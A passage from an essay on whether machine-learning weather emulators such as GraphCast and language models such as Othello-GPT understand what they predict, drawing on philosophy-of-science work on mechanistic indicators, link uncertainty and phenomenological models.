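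"The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models" predicts that large statistical models will do best on problems with huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and human intelligence on problems with limited knowledge and strong causal mechanisms. Weather has both an enormous record and strong causal mechanisms, so it doesn't fit clearly into either group. Emulators have done best at ordinary forecasts, where the record is rich. Their known weaknesses, such as responses to a suddenly warmer ocean, are mostly in conditions the record doesn't cover. This pattern fits the paper's idea of a different mode of understanding, but it would also fit a system with no understanding at all, so the term adds little unless someone derives specific predictions from it.

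### Degrees of understanding inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), who helped re-examine the taxi networks, offer a more testable account in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each tied to something researchers can look for inside a network. At the lowest level, the network has a feature that represents one thing across its many appearances. At the next, it connects features into facts and keeps them up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board. At the highest, it replaces many memorized cases with a compact circuit that computes the answer from a principle.

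Their clearest example of such a circuit comes from a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 exceeds 113 by 13. The network first memorized its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get almost all unseen sums right. Researchers found that it was treating each number $a$ as a rotation through the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/113$, or a multiple of it, and combining two rotations with the formula

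$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

together with the matching one for sines. When they disabled everything except this circuit, they could measure how well it worked on its own.

GraphCast arguably meets the lowest level, because researchers can use its cyclone features to strengthen or weaken a forecast storm. The middle level is harder to apply, because GraphCast receives the present state of the weather as input and doesn't have to infer it. The best evidence for this level is that GraphCast's later layers represent a cyclone closer to its future position. For the highest level, researchers would need to find something like a circuit that turns the wind at the rate set by the Coriolis effect, at every latitude and in every kind of weather. Studies of GraphCast's interior have so far found features and gradual changes of scale, but no such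 circuit.

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss an objection based on climate models. Jet streams appear in a climate model's output, and a suitable program could detect them, but the model has no variable that stands for a jet stream. Nobody would say that the model understands jet streams, so the objection is that we have no reason to say Othello-GPT understands the board. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simple linear form, that the arrangement of its internal directions resembles the board's layout, and that changing the representation changes the moves. The last reply is the most convincing, because they acknowledge that some of the resemblance may come from the probes.

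By this standard, an emulator with a usable cyclone feature has something that a conventional climate model lacks, even though the climate model contains the laws of motion. The standard concerns how a network organizes what it has learned, and the climate model didn't learn those laws because its programmers supplied them. The account also allows one network to use different methods for different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz expect principles and shortcuts to coexist, as they seem to in Othello-GPT late in a game, so a conclusion about how GraphCast predicts cyclones would not necessarily apply to how it predicts rainfall.

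### Do people understand more because of it?

Whether a network understands the weather is a separate question from whether people come to understand it by using the network. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart distinguishes three possible holders of understanding: individual people who use AI as a tool, teams that may include AI, and the AI itself. As a team, a hurricane forecaster and DeepMind's model could know where a storm is going even if neither could explain why the model was right.

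In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from a network whose workings are hidden. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan compares three networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but partly by picking up doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. A third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although it relied partly on grooming and photographic style. All three networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't be why the first offers more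 understanding than the third.

For emulators, the strength of the link depends on the question. The link is strong for where a storm will go, because daily scores test those forecasts. For why Xynthia strengthened, the physics-based adjoint independently supported SFNO's gradients, so a meteorologist can use them in an explanation. The gradients also show an influence from the upper atmosphere, but this has no such support and could be a discovery or a fault in the network.

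Sullivan's case for opacity relies partly on a comparison with a program that computes factorials, whose user doesn't need to know how it multiplies. But the user does know what a factorial is, and nobody has a comparable description of the function that GraphCast computes, apart from GraphCast itself. The laws of physics partly make up for this in weather, because they determine roughly what the function should be, but most language tasks have no equivalent.

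Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle. Networks trained on data already have an empirical link to the world, but people don't know the causal mechanisms behind the relationships the networks find. Jensen therefore classes them as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without its mechanism, as Kepler's ellipses did. This description fits emulators well, but it also suggests a limit on what they can teach. Meteorologists already know the mechanism behind large-scale winds, so an emulator adds little there. They would learn most from a network that found something new about clouds, but that is where they have the least independent knowledge to check it against.

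Some scientists worried about this trade-off before emulators worked well. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) discusses a complaint that atmospheric science had been turning from understanding the atmosphere to "imitating it numerically". The complaint was about physics-based simulations, whose results can also be too complicated to trace back to the equations. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that scientists would not be satisfied even with a machine that made extremely good predictions if they did not understand how it made them.

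*Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) proposes arranging models of the same process from simple to complex and finding out what each added piece of complexity contributes. If a model with three adjustable numbers predicted a cloud process almost as well as a network with three million, people could understand the process better by studying the three numbers, whether or not the large network understood it.

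People can also learn from something that has no understanding. Lorenz learned about the limits of forecasting from an archive of old weather maps. A student can likewise learn from a language model, as from a textbook, why warm air lifts a pressure surface, provided the explanation is correct.
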